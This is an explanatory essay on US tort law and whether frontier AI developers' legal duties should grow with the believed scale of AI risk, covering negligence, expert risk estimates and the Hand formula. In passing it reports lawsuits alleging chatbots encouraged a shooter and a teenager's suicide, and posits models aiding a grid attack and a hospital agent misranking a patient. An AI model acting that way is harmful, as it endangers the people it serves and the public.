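# Should the legal duties of AI developers grow with the believed size of AI's impact?

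## What a legal duty is and how it can grow with danger

A legal duty is an obligation that a court will enforce. In the United States, most of the duties that matter for dangerous activities come from tort law, the part of civil law that lets people who have been harmed sue those responsible. Courts have long required more of people who do more dangerous things. For example, a company that stores explosives in a town carries a heavier legal burden than one that stores furniture. It is harder to decide whether the same should hold for artificial intelligence, because people disagree widely about how dangerous or important the technology is. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that some leading researchers and executives expect AI agents more capable than any human in nearly every field within the decade. Other people expect useful but fairly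 ordinary software. The question mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Suppose one of these companies has trained a model, and its testers find that, with some coaxing, it can help an attacker disable a power grid. Nearly all customers would use the model for harmless things, and engineers at electric utilities could use it to find and fix the same weaknesses an attacker would look for. The company must decide whether to release the model now, spend months on safeguards first, offer it to a few vetted customers, or withhold it. Real companies face such choices. In April 2026, Anthropic delayed the public release of a model because of its skill at hacking.

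### The parts of a negligence claim

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes "legally cognizable harm to persons or property", meaning harm that courts recognise. The plaintiff is the party who sues, the defendant is the party sued, and damages are the money a court awards. Suppose the developer releases its model, an attacker uses it to black out a region, and a man on a home ventilator dies. The attacker is the obvious wrongdoer, but he may be abroad, unknown or penniless, so the man's family will seek damages from the developer.

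Judges, far more than legislators, have made the law that governs such a suit, state by state. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, tries to bring some order to this law by publishing Restatements, which summarise the common law and often nudge it in a particular direction. A Restatement binds no court, but it can change the law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes how the Institute's 1964 text on strict liability for products spread through the states within a few years. By the mid-1970s, most states had adopted provisions identical or similar to the Restatement's, according to Justia's *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States*.

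To win in negligence, the family must establish a duty, a breach of it, causation and harm.

The duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure others. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. A risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised it beforehand. The developer's best defence is that a criminal's act came between its own conduct and the victim's injury. American courts now tend to accept this defence only if the defendant could not have foreseen the crime, although some have shielded gun makers even from liability for foreseeable misuse. OpenAI is now contesting this point in a lawsuit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April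 2025, brought by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Breach means failing to take the care the law required. Courts often treat violating a safety statute as strong evidence of breach, and they give similar weight to a company's failure to follow its industry's safety practices. If every other frontier developer screened its models for help with attacks on infrastructure and this one did not, the family has a strong argument for breach.

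To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach. If the attacker could have got the same help from a rival's model, the developer may escape liability. Victims may also never find out that an AI system was involved.

The death clearly counts as harm, and so does a burnt-out transformer. Courts are much less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses such as lost revenue. A long blackout closes thousands of shops and factories that suffer no physical damage, so courts may never make the developer pay for a large part of the losses.

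The judge decides whether a duty existed, as a question of law, and can dismiss the case if it did not. The jury normally decides breach, causation and the amount of damages. Foreseeability bears on both duty and breach. Van der Merwe and colleagues call the concept nebulous and pliable, because judges sometimes label an injury unforeseeable when they think liability would be unfair. Whether a judge or a jury assesses the likelihood of a grid attack may therefore depend on the state. More often neither will, because the vast majority of tort cases end in settlement or dismissal. Developers therefore usually act on their lawyers' guess at what a jury might do.

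### Negligence, strict liability and fiduciary duty

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, so it depends on how the developer acted. A developer that tested its model thoroughly, fixed the problems it could and limited access to the capabilities it could not make safe could still contribute to a blackout, but it would not owe the family damages for negligence.

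Strict liability makes the defendant pay for harm it caused, however careful it was. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball gives the example of a neighbour whose dog slips through the fence and damages a car. The neighbour pays, no matter how well he built the fence. Under this rule, the family would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but they would still have to prove that the model helped cause the blackout. Courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, which remain seriously risky even with reasonable care, and are reluctant to add more. Products liability, the law of defective goods, in practice mixes strict rules with negligence-like ones in proportions that vary by state, though lawyers often call it strict too.

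Fiduciary duty is the duty of someone entrusted with another's interests to serve them loyally and carefully. A company's directors ordinarily owe it to the company and its shareholders, and outsiders cannot invoke it. If the developer's board received a memo about the grid problem and never discussed it, and the company then faced ruinous claims after the blackout, shareholders may sue the directors for the company's losses. The dead man's family cannot join that suit, even though his death led to it.

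### What applies to AI developers now

Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. But negligence law has gaps. For example, if a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer has no negligence claim under existing doctrine because the loss is purely financial.

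Courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), but no state court has clearly resolved whether an AI model is a product. The distinction matters because a person hurt by a product can sometimes recover for a defect without showing that the manufacturer was careless, while a person hurt by a service normally has to prove negligence.

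A federal court in Florida ruled differently in 2025. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had been using the company's chatbot app. The court treated the app as a product for her claims because they concerned specific design features, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeal court had reviewed the ruling. A month later, a California court grouped twelve suits against OpenAI under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". In its filings there, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "a software-based service". OpenAI also argues in the Florida State University litigation that ChatGPT cannot count as a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

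Even if plaintiffs clearly won on this point, products liability would leave some cases out. It applies to products that are sold or distributed commercially, so it does not cover a model that a company uses only internally or one that is stolen. If the grid attacker had copied the model from the developer's servers before its release, the family would again have to rely on negligence and argue that the company's security was inadequate.

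Negligence alone can expose companies to serious liability. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, while courts were still divided over whether social media platforms are products, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and many of their claims resemble those the states had recently settled with Meta, as Bernard and Hendrix describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The private suits mostly concern individual users and the people around them, so they give courts little occasion to decide whether a developer owes a greater duty because its models might one day do damage on the scale of a blackout.

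### Five things that can grow

Someone who wants a developer's duties to grow with the danger may mean any of five changes, and a person can favour one and oppose the rest.

The care required can rise with the danger. The developer might owe six months of outside testing before releasing the model that helps with grid attacks, but only a week for an ordinary model. Negligence law already allows for this, since the Hand formula, a common test of breach, compares the burden of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. Liability can also move from fault to no fault. That change happens all at once, because a careful developer who would pay nothing under a fault rule must pay for whatever harm it causes under a no-fault rule.

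Damages can grow too. Compensation already rises with the injury, so the argument is mainly over punitive damages, which go beyond what the victim lost. A court might use them to make the developer pay for the far worse blackout it risked but happened to avoid. Directors' duties can also become stricter, so that a board warned about the grid would have to investigate and could not leave the matter to managers. Finally, legislators can impose obligations in advance that apply even if no attack ever happens, such as a licence or a test that the model must pass before release. California and New York already require safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers.

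If a company can cause a blackout costing billions, and other people will bear most of that cost, a duty fixed at the level of ordinary software gives it too little reason to spend money on prevention. This is the case for duties that grow with danger, and California's legislature accepted a version of it in 2025, when it declared that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

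The developer's duty would depend on the probability of an attack, which is hard to estimate. Suppose the blackout would cost $10 billion and a safeguard that would certainly prevent it costs $5 million. An expert who puts the chance of the attack at one in 100,000 would calculate an expected loss of $100,000 and consider the safeguard a waste of money. At one in a thousand, the expected loss is $10 million, twice the price of the safeguard. At one in ten, it is $1 billion, and leaving the safeguard out looks reckless. There is no long record of AI-assisted grid attacks to show which estimate is right, so the developer's duty could depend on which expert a jury happened to believe.

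Ball gives an example of this from outside AI. A San Francisco jury awarded $289 million, later cut to $21 million on appeal, to a groundskeeper who blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency had rated Roundup's main ingredient an unlikely carcinogen, and Ball thinks it strange that juries can overrule expert regulators. He leaves out that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed the same chemical as probably carcinogenic in 2015. That makes the case a better illustration than he intended, because the jurors had to decide a question on which experts disagreed.

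A duty that depends on what a developer believes may also penalise developers for being candid. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that when AI companies acknowledge the possibility of serious misuse, they help to show that the misuse was foreseeable. A developer that tests whether its model can help attack a power grid, and publishes the result, gives plaintiffs evidence to use against it. Ramakrishnan regards this as a perverse feature of tort liability, because society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models can do. In June 2026, for instance, OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. If that report increased OpenAI's legal duties, a rival with an equally capable model might prefer not to run the test.

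Much of the value of a powerful model goes to people who never pay its developer, such as households that keep their electricity because an engineer used the model to repair the grid. A company that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may hold back a model that would have done more good than harm. Ball recalls that after American courts expanded liability in the middle of the twentieth century, many vaccine makers closed or left the US market, and soaring insurance costs nearly put day-care centres out of business. Those episodes show that heavy liability can drive out useful products and services, but they are weaker evidence against a duty scaled to danger, since part of Ball's complaint is that plaintiffs sued large companies regardless of how much harm the companies had done.

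### Three meanings of "believed"

So far "belief" has meant several different things. Suppose the developer's managers privately put the chance of a grid attack at one in 10,000. A month of competent testing, which they skipped, would have pointed to one in 500. State legislators, after hearing from worried witnesses, act as though the chance were one in 20.

A plaintiff uses emails, test reports and testimony to prove what particular people at the developer believed. Those beliefs matter most for punitive damages and the duties of directors. Negligence depends mainly on what the developer should have believed, which is a judgment about a reasonable developer in the same position. Society's beliefs appear in legislation, expert surveys, insurance prices and opinion polls, and they matter most when lawmakers write rules in advance.

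The managers' sincerity in the example is no defence if a reasonable developer would have run the tests. This partly answers the worry about candour, because a company cannot always protect itself by refusing to test. Some of the worry remains, since a plaintiff will find it much harder to prove what a test would have shown than to produce a report of a test that was run. It is also unclear how the law should treat executives who say publicly that their technology could end in catastrophe when most of their competitors are unconcerned. They may be better informed than their competitors or only more anxious, and a court would have to decide which before it could say whether they owed more care.

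## Deciding whose estimate of the risk counts

A court that tried to match a developer's duty to the size of the danger would need an estimate of the risk, and existing estimates differ by a factor of a thousand or more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the probabilities that prominent people have given for an AI catastrophe. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said 10 to 25%, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said less than 0.01%. The list draws on second-hand sources and mixes definitions, since some people meant human extinction and others a permanent loss of control. Even so, both men held senior posts at companies that build AI, so a judge could not choose between their estimates by preferring insiders to outsiders.

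Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of making models do what people intend. In September 2026, he put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). The same week, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

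### What surveys and panels have found

Surveys are better evidence than individual remarks because everyone answers the same question. The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). Some of the newest figures come from its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers the round held in May and June of that year.

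*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Its 272 experts assumed that companies and governments would add no new safeguards. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers about human extinction, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalysed 1,321 of the answers.

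| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the institute's panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity, by 2030 | Median 0.08% if AI progresses slowly, 1% if rapidly |
| Experts on the institute's panel, 2026 | The same catastrophe, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progresses slowly, 10% if rapidly |
| The institute's whole panel, 2026 | AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | Median 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters), 35% (public) |
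| Experts in Saeri and colleagues' study, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous AI capabilities, by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |

Experts and superforecasters nearly agree on the likelihood of an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, but they have disagreed far more about larger disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and domain experts put it at 12%, as Hadshar recounts. The institute also brought together 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, according to the institute's *Results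 from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

Courts will only hear cases about disasters that courts survive, and forecasters seem to disagree less about those. The 2026 panel most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which is close to the blackout example. The 62% figure is less alarming than it looks, because an accident that killed 50 people would count even if it did little other damage.

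People disagree about the danger partly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. The experts' estimate for 2030 is about twelve times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts explained only about half of the variation in the panel's earlier forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty explained the rest. A court therefore would not get a firm number by choosing one expert.

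It is also unclear who the experts are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many people who are highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Safety specialists know those ideas, but some chose the field because they were already worried. Experts' opinions about policy don't show how large they think the risk is. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but a person could hold that view whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

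These figures all describe AI as a whole, over years or decades, whoever builds it. The jury in the blackout case would instead have to judge how much one company added to the risk by releasing one model, and a 62% chance of some AI disaster by 2050 is compatible with almost any answer. A legislature writing a rule for the whole industry can use the surveys more directly.

### What the developer should have known

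In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English court refused to let a defendant's own opinion of a risk decide his case. He had stacked hay near his neighbour's cottages, and people warned him for weeks that it might catch fire by itself. He had insured the hay and said he would chance it. It caught fire, and the fire spread to the cottages. His lawyers argued that he should not have to pay if he had honestly followed his own best judgment, however poor. The judges instead asked what a man of ordinary prudence would have done, because a standard that varied with each person's judgment would be too vague to apply.

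American courts also use this objective standard. Under it, a chief executive does not owe less care for sincerely regarding AI risk as science fiction, or more care merely for being anxious about it.

Knowing more about a risk does raise the duty. Under the Restatement, a jury can take into account any knowledge or skill that a defendant has beyond what most people have, but ignorance does not lower the standard. In the English case *Stokes v. GKN* (1968), the judge similarly said that an employer who knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than average precautions. If a developer's testers find that its model can disable a power grid, the developer must act on that finding even if nobody else in the industry knows about it.

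Courts expect manufacturers to know a good deal about their products. Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation for more than thirty years and developed asbestosis and a fatal cancer. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held the insulation's manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. They had to keep up with the science and test their own products, and the more dangerous a product might be, the more research they had to do. None of them had ever tested how asbestos affected insulation workers.

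Under *Borel*, a manufacturer's duty to investigate its product's risks grows with the danger. *Borel* was a product liability case, so it applies most directly to AI developers where courts treat a model as a product. In a negligence case, a court could reach much the same result by asking what a reasonable frontier developer would have known.

The asbestos makers could have consulted the medical literature, because doctors had been writing about asbestosis since the 1920s. AI developers have no equally settled science to consult. If competent experts put the chance of a grid attack anywhere between one in 500 and one in 100,000, a court that holds the developer to expert knowledge can rule out estimates outside that range but still has to choose among those within it.

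European product law tends to favour the more worried experts. A producer can escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. In 1997 the European Union's Court of Justice held that the test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, whatever the industry's usual practice. An adviser to the court, its Advocate General, thought that a single isolated opinion that a product was hazardous could defeat the defence. A new directive keeps a version of the defence and extends liability to software put on the market after 9 December 2026. Because so many AI researchers are publicly worried, developers in Europe may find it hard to argue that nobody could have known.

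### Foreseeability when the model acts on its own

Even a developer that knows its technology is risky may say that nobody could have predicted the particular accident. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, considers this defence for autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. In his example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer argues that the agent's planning interacted with the hospital's data in a way no reasonable developer could have anticipated.

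Foreseeability comes up at three points in a negligence case, and the defence is stronger at some than at others. Most state courts treat foreseeability as important when the judge decides whether the developer owed a duty, and many look closely at the plaintiff's particular injury. The hospital developer might win at this point, before any jury hears the case. Some states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, have removed foreseeability from the duty question partly for this reason.

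When the jury decides whether the developer breached its duty, it considers how likely and how severe the harm would have seemed to a reasonable person in the developer's position. It need not find that anyone could have predicted the exact injury. The jury also decides proximate cause, which limits liability to harm reasonably closely connected to the wrong. Even after a breach, the developer can still win on proximate cause if the injury was of a different kind from the risks the developer created, or came about through a bizarre chain of events.

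Abungu thinks courts should let developers benefit less from their models' unpredictability, because the developers chose it. He calls engineers' decisions about what to specify in detail and what to leave to the system "abstraction choices". A developer that picks a huge neural network over a simpler, more transparent method gains performance but gives up the ability to explain what the model does. A developer that trains a model by rewarding good results instead of prescribing each step also gives up some ability to predict what the model will do.

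He would therefore have judges at the duty stage treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the developer's autonomous agent. Some states presume a duty but let judges set it aside on policy grounds. He would allow this only in extraordinary cases, such as a serious threat to national security. He would not change the rules on breach and proximate cause. The heart patient's family would get their case to a jury, which could still find that the developer had been careful.

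Abungu's argument works better for autonomy than for opacity. A developer can decide whether its agent may reorder an operating list without a doctor's approval. But it cannot get a frontier model's abilities from a decision tree or the other transparent methods Abungu mentions, so in practice it must choose between an opaque model and a much weaker one. Some tort scholars also object that people cannot take precautions against what they cannot foresee. Abungu answers that developers might still become more cautious in general, and that compensating injured people is worthwhile in itself.

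A court could not use his proposal to determine how large the risk was. A one-in-a-million malfunction and a one-in-ten malfunction would both fall into his category, so the jury would still have to decide at the breach stage whose estimate to believe.

### Getting an estimate in front of a jury

Juries usually hear estimates of risk from expert witnesses, whom federal judges screen first. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a judge considers whether the expert's method is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards govern its use and whether the field accepts it. A personal estimate that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone does badly on nearly all of these criteria. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's own word.

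LeCun's figure would be no more admissible than Amodei's. But excluding both would favor the defendant, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof and loses without admissible evidence of the risk.

A witness in the blackout case could avoid this problem by describing experiments that tested how often the model completed each stage of a simulated attack, how much it helped an unskilled person, and which safeguards stopped it. Other experts could repeat those tests, and the jury could decide whether the developer had been careless without hearing any overall probability. State courts have their own rules on expert evidence. California's matter because so many suits against OpenAI are there, and they let a judge reject a new scientific technique that the field does not generally accept, or an opinion that rests on speculation.

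Plaintiffs may also struggle to find an independent expert witness. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the frontier developers founded many of the leading independent testing organisations, and that some probably still hold shares in their old companies. The organisations also depend on the developers for access to the models, and academics have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. He would let a plaintiff reach the jury without an expert when a model had clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself. That would help the blackout victims less, since the model did what the attacker asked.

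If a judge asked AI systems for a neutral estimate of the risk, their agreement would be weak evidence. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human researchers gave. But the models learned from overlapping text, which probably included the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. A court that treated the models as separate witnesses would therefore count much of the same evidence repeatedly.

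### What a developer's own words prove

Plaintiffs can generally use a company's own statements against it. Under the federal rules of evidence, those statements include what its employees say, while they work there, about matters within the scope of their jobs. If someone sued Anthropic over a catastrophe, Hubinger's estimate might therefore be admissible even though he was giving a personal view.

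A company's warning that AI could kill everyone might not prove very much, since it does not show that the company knew its model could help attack a power grid. But the warning does make it awkward for the company to argue that it was selling ordinary software. It could also support punitive damages, which courts award against defendants who consciously disregard a known and substantial danger. The company could answer that its executives were urging governments to act, or that they believed the world would be safer with a careful company at the frontier.

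Safety frameworks are more specific. In them, a developer lists the capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. If the framework in the blackout case had promised outside testing for any model that could attack infrastructure, and the company skipped it, the jury would learn that the company had recognised the risk and thought of a precaution. Courts often admit a company's internal rules as evidence but do not treat them as the legal standard, partly because doing so would punish companies for setting themselves higher standards than the law does.

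Test reports are the most specific of all, and both sides can use them. The complaint against OpenAI over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. In its answer, OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly before release, including on users' mental health, and that the model passed. If the jury believes OpenAI, its testing will help show that it was careful. But a developer that finds a serious danger and releases the model anyway is in a much worse position than one that never tested for it.

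### Why a developer may prefer not to know

Any system of compensation would penalise candour in the way Ramakrishnan complains of. Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid learning that their products are dangerous, and in a lawsuit a test report can help prove that a product caused harm as well as that the company knew of the danger. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive, but regulators can require them to test and report. Ramakrishnan thinks AI developers face no comparable rules.

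Suppose, for example, that an accident has done $100 million of damage. The victims have a 40% chance of winning if a damning test report exists, but only a 10% chance if the developer never ran the test. The report raises the developer's expected damages from $10 million to $40 million. The test might have prevented the accident, and a developer that expected this would have a reason to run it, but one thinking mainly about lawsuits might not.

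Strict liability would only partly help, because proof that the developer knew of the danger would still expose it to punitive damages and encourage jurors to award more. Strict liability would also give the developer a stronger reason to avoid producing evidence that its model caused harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy. The company can log what users do with a model on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, victims of a cyberattack may never be able to show which model the attacker used. The riskier kind of release therefore offers more legal protection. A negligence rule at least gives the company a reason not to publish, since a jury might consider the release itself careless.

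He suggests four changes that legislators could make. A developer that lost a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had not at least made a reasonable effort to discover and disclose the harm. It could also owe them for failing to hire competent independent investigators. After certain catastrophes, its officers and directors could be personally liable if the company had used no such investigators. Finally, the company or its leaders could face penalties if the company had left out a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might well have prevented the disaster. This last proposal avoids the argument about probabilities, because it would in effect hold a developer to the judgment of its most careful competitor.

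The weakness of the extra damages is that a developer pays them only if it loses. In the example above, a developer that never ran the test has a 10% chance of losing, so the extra damages would have to reach $300 million, three times the harm, before it could expect to pay as much as a developer that ran the test. Legislators could instead keep test results out of court, as a federal rule does when it stops plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence. That would remove the penalty for testing, but injured people would lose some of their best evidence.

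Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks and to let independent parties check that they do it properly. In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the better tool for the time being, since highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, but he now thinks they are appearing.

### Combining estimates that disagree

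If no single expert's estimate deserves to prevail, a court or regulator could combine several. Suppose three experts put the chance of the grid attack at 10%, 1% and 0.01%. The arithmetic mean (the sum of the estimates divided by three) is about 3.7%, and the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is about 0.46%. The choice of mean therefore changes the combined estimate by a factor of about eight.

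If a blackout would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is about $367 million using the arithmetic mean of the risk estimates and $46 million using the geometric mean. Suppose the developer could have prevented the attack by offering the model only to vetted customers, at a cost of $200 million. It should have done so only if the arithmetic mean is the right one to use.

The arithmetic mean is right if the three experts are equally likely to be correct, because the overall chance is then a third of the sum of their estimates. The 10% estimate accounts for about nine-tenths of the result. The geometric mean suits experts who tend to be wrong by multiples, because an estimate ten times too high cancels out one ten times too low.

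Both means are easy to manipulate. If the sceptic says one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the geometric mean drops to 0.1% and the arithmetic mean hardly moves. If the worried expert says 50% instead of 10%, the arithmetic mean jumps to 17%, while the geometric mean only rises to about 0.8%. In a trial, where each side hires its own witnesses, plaintiffs would gain from finding an alarmist if the court used the arithmetic mean, and defendants would gain from finding an extreme sceptic if it used the geometric mean. Neither tactic changes the median, which is 1% here, but with three witnesses the median is just the middle witness's estimate.

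The choice of average also affects the results of real surveys. In the 2023 survey, the arithmetic mean was more than three times the median, and the geometric mean would be zero because some researchers answered 0%. Saeri and colleagues report means and the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, which may explain some of the difference between their results. Saeri and colleagues also caution that their figures summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated to how often such events happen.

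### Matching the estimate to the decision

A court deciding on punishment should examine what the developer believed. A company that thought an attack was likely and released the model anyway is more blameworthy than one that made an honest mistake. But the developer's belief is a poor measure of how much care it owed, because a developer confident that its model was safe would owe less than a worried developer with an identical model.

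In a negligence suit, the best starting point is the reasonable expert's estimate, plus anything else the developer actually knew. The jury will often not need an exact figure. In the first version of the blackout example, a $5 million safeguard would have prevented a $10 billion loss, so it was worth buying if the chance of an attack was above one in 2,000. The jury would only have to decide whether a reasonable expert would have put the chance above that threshold. Both ways of averaging the three experts' estimates give a figure well above it. The experts' disagreement begins to matter when the precaution is expensive, as with the $200 million restriction to vetted customers, where the threshold is 2%.

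A pooled estimate is more useful to a legislature or regulator than to a jury. Officials can choose a panel before any dispute arises and decide how to average its answers before seeing them. They can also compare the result with what insurers charge, where insurers will quote a price.

Relying on the worst credible estimate is most attractive when the harm would be irreversible, for instance when someone asks a court to block a release. But one can nearly always find a qualified person who expects something worse. Applying this standard to every model would also keep the blackout developer's product from the engineers who would have used it to repair the grid. The European approach is more limited, because it uses a minority opinion only to rule out the excuse that nobody could have known.

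## Working out how much care was reasonable

Once a court has settled how large the risk would have looked to a reasonable developer, it must decide how much the developer should have done about it. American lawyers usually begin with *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor during the Second World War. Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, decided who should bear the loss.

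The barge *Anna C* belonged to the Conners Marine Company and was carrying flour for the US government. On 4 January 1944 she lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied up outside her. Two men from a tug came aboard to adjust the lines that held the group to the pier, and did it badly. All six barges drifted off, the *Anna C* ran into a tanker, and the tanker's propeller broke a hole near her bottom. Tugs with pumps were close enough to keep her afloat, but the bargee, whose job was to look after her, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. Nobody knew she was leaking, and she sank with her cargo.

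The tug's side had clearly been careless. Hand had to decide whether Conners had been careless too, by leaving its barge unattended, because it would then have to bear part of its own loss. Earlier cases about absent bargees pointed in both directions, and he thought no general rule could cover them. The owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who left out a precaution was liable if

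B < P × L.

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He observed that the danger was greater because the harbour was crowded, tugs were constantly moving barges, wartime work was hurried and January days were short. But he also said that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that Conners should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. The bargee had made up his excuse, so Conners had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

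The formula is easy to misread, because P × L looks like the whole risk and few precautions remove the whole risk. Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, points out that P should be the difference the precaution makes to the probability. If the chance of injury is P₀ without the precaution and P₁ with it, leaving it out is negligent when

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L.

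Pandya (2025), in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, describes a railway whose engines have a 50% chance each year of starting a fire that destroys $200,000 of crops, an expected loss of $100,000 a year. Electrifying the line would prevent every fire but cost $200,000 a year, so the railway need not do it. Spark arresters would cost $35,000 and lower the chance of a fire to 30%, reducing the expected loss by $40,000, so the railway must fit them. If the arresters cost $50,000, the railway could leave them off, because they would cost more than the $40,000 they saved, even though they would cost less than the total expected loss of $100,000.

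Two precautions can also be worth buying together even if neither is worth buying alone. In a variation on the example, the spark arresters cost $50,000, and a water tank for putting out fires costs $15,000 and saves only $12,500 by itself. Together they cost $65,000 and save $89,500. An AI developer therefore cannot always defend itself by arguing that each missing safeguard was not worth its cost on its own. For example, software that flags suspicious requests and staff who read the alerts and can cut off an attacker are each of little use without the other.

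### One standard, different amounts of care

The current Restatement keeps Hand's three factors without the multiplication. Its text, as given in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, requires a person to take reasonable care under all the circumstances. The main considerations are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions. The same standard applies to riding a bicycle and running a chemical plant, but the plant's operator has to do far more to meet it.

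For a long time, courts doubted that reasonable care was enough for some businesses. Steam railways injured so many passengers in the nineteenth century that nearly every state required common carriers (companies that carry any member of the public who pays) to use the highest possible care. A court that considered frontier AI comparable to steam railways might want to hold its developers to the same standard.

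New York gave up the rule in *Bethel v. New York City Transit Authority* (Levine, 1998). In 1989, a seat on a Manhattan bus collapsed when a passenger sat down, badly injuring his back. He could not show that the transit authority knew the seat was faulty, but he argued that mechanics should have noticed when they made repairs 11 days earlier. The trial judge told the jury that the authority owed "the highest degree of care that human prudence and foresight can suggest", and the jury found for the passenger. The state's highest court, in an opinion by Levine, held that this instruction was wrong and ordered a new trial.

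Public transport had become at least as safe as private cars, so the original reason for the rule no longer applied. Levine also thought the rule had never made much sense. It covered a defective seat but not a careless driver or a broken station platform, and it encouraged jurors to look for fault in whatever the carrier had done. Ordinary reasonable care was flexible enough to deal with dangerous activities, and New York courts had already used it to hold an electricity company liable for running high-voltage lines through a residential neighbourhood without precautions to match the extreme danger.

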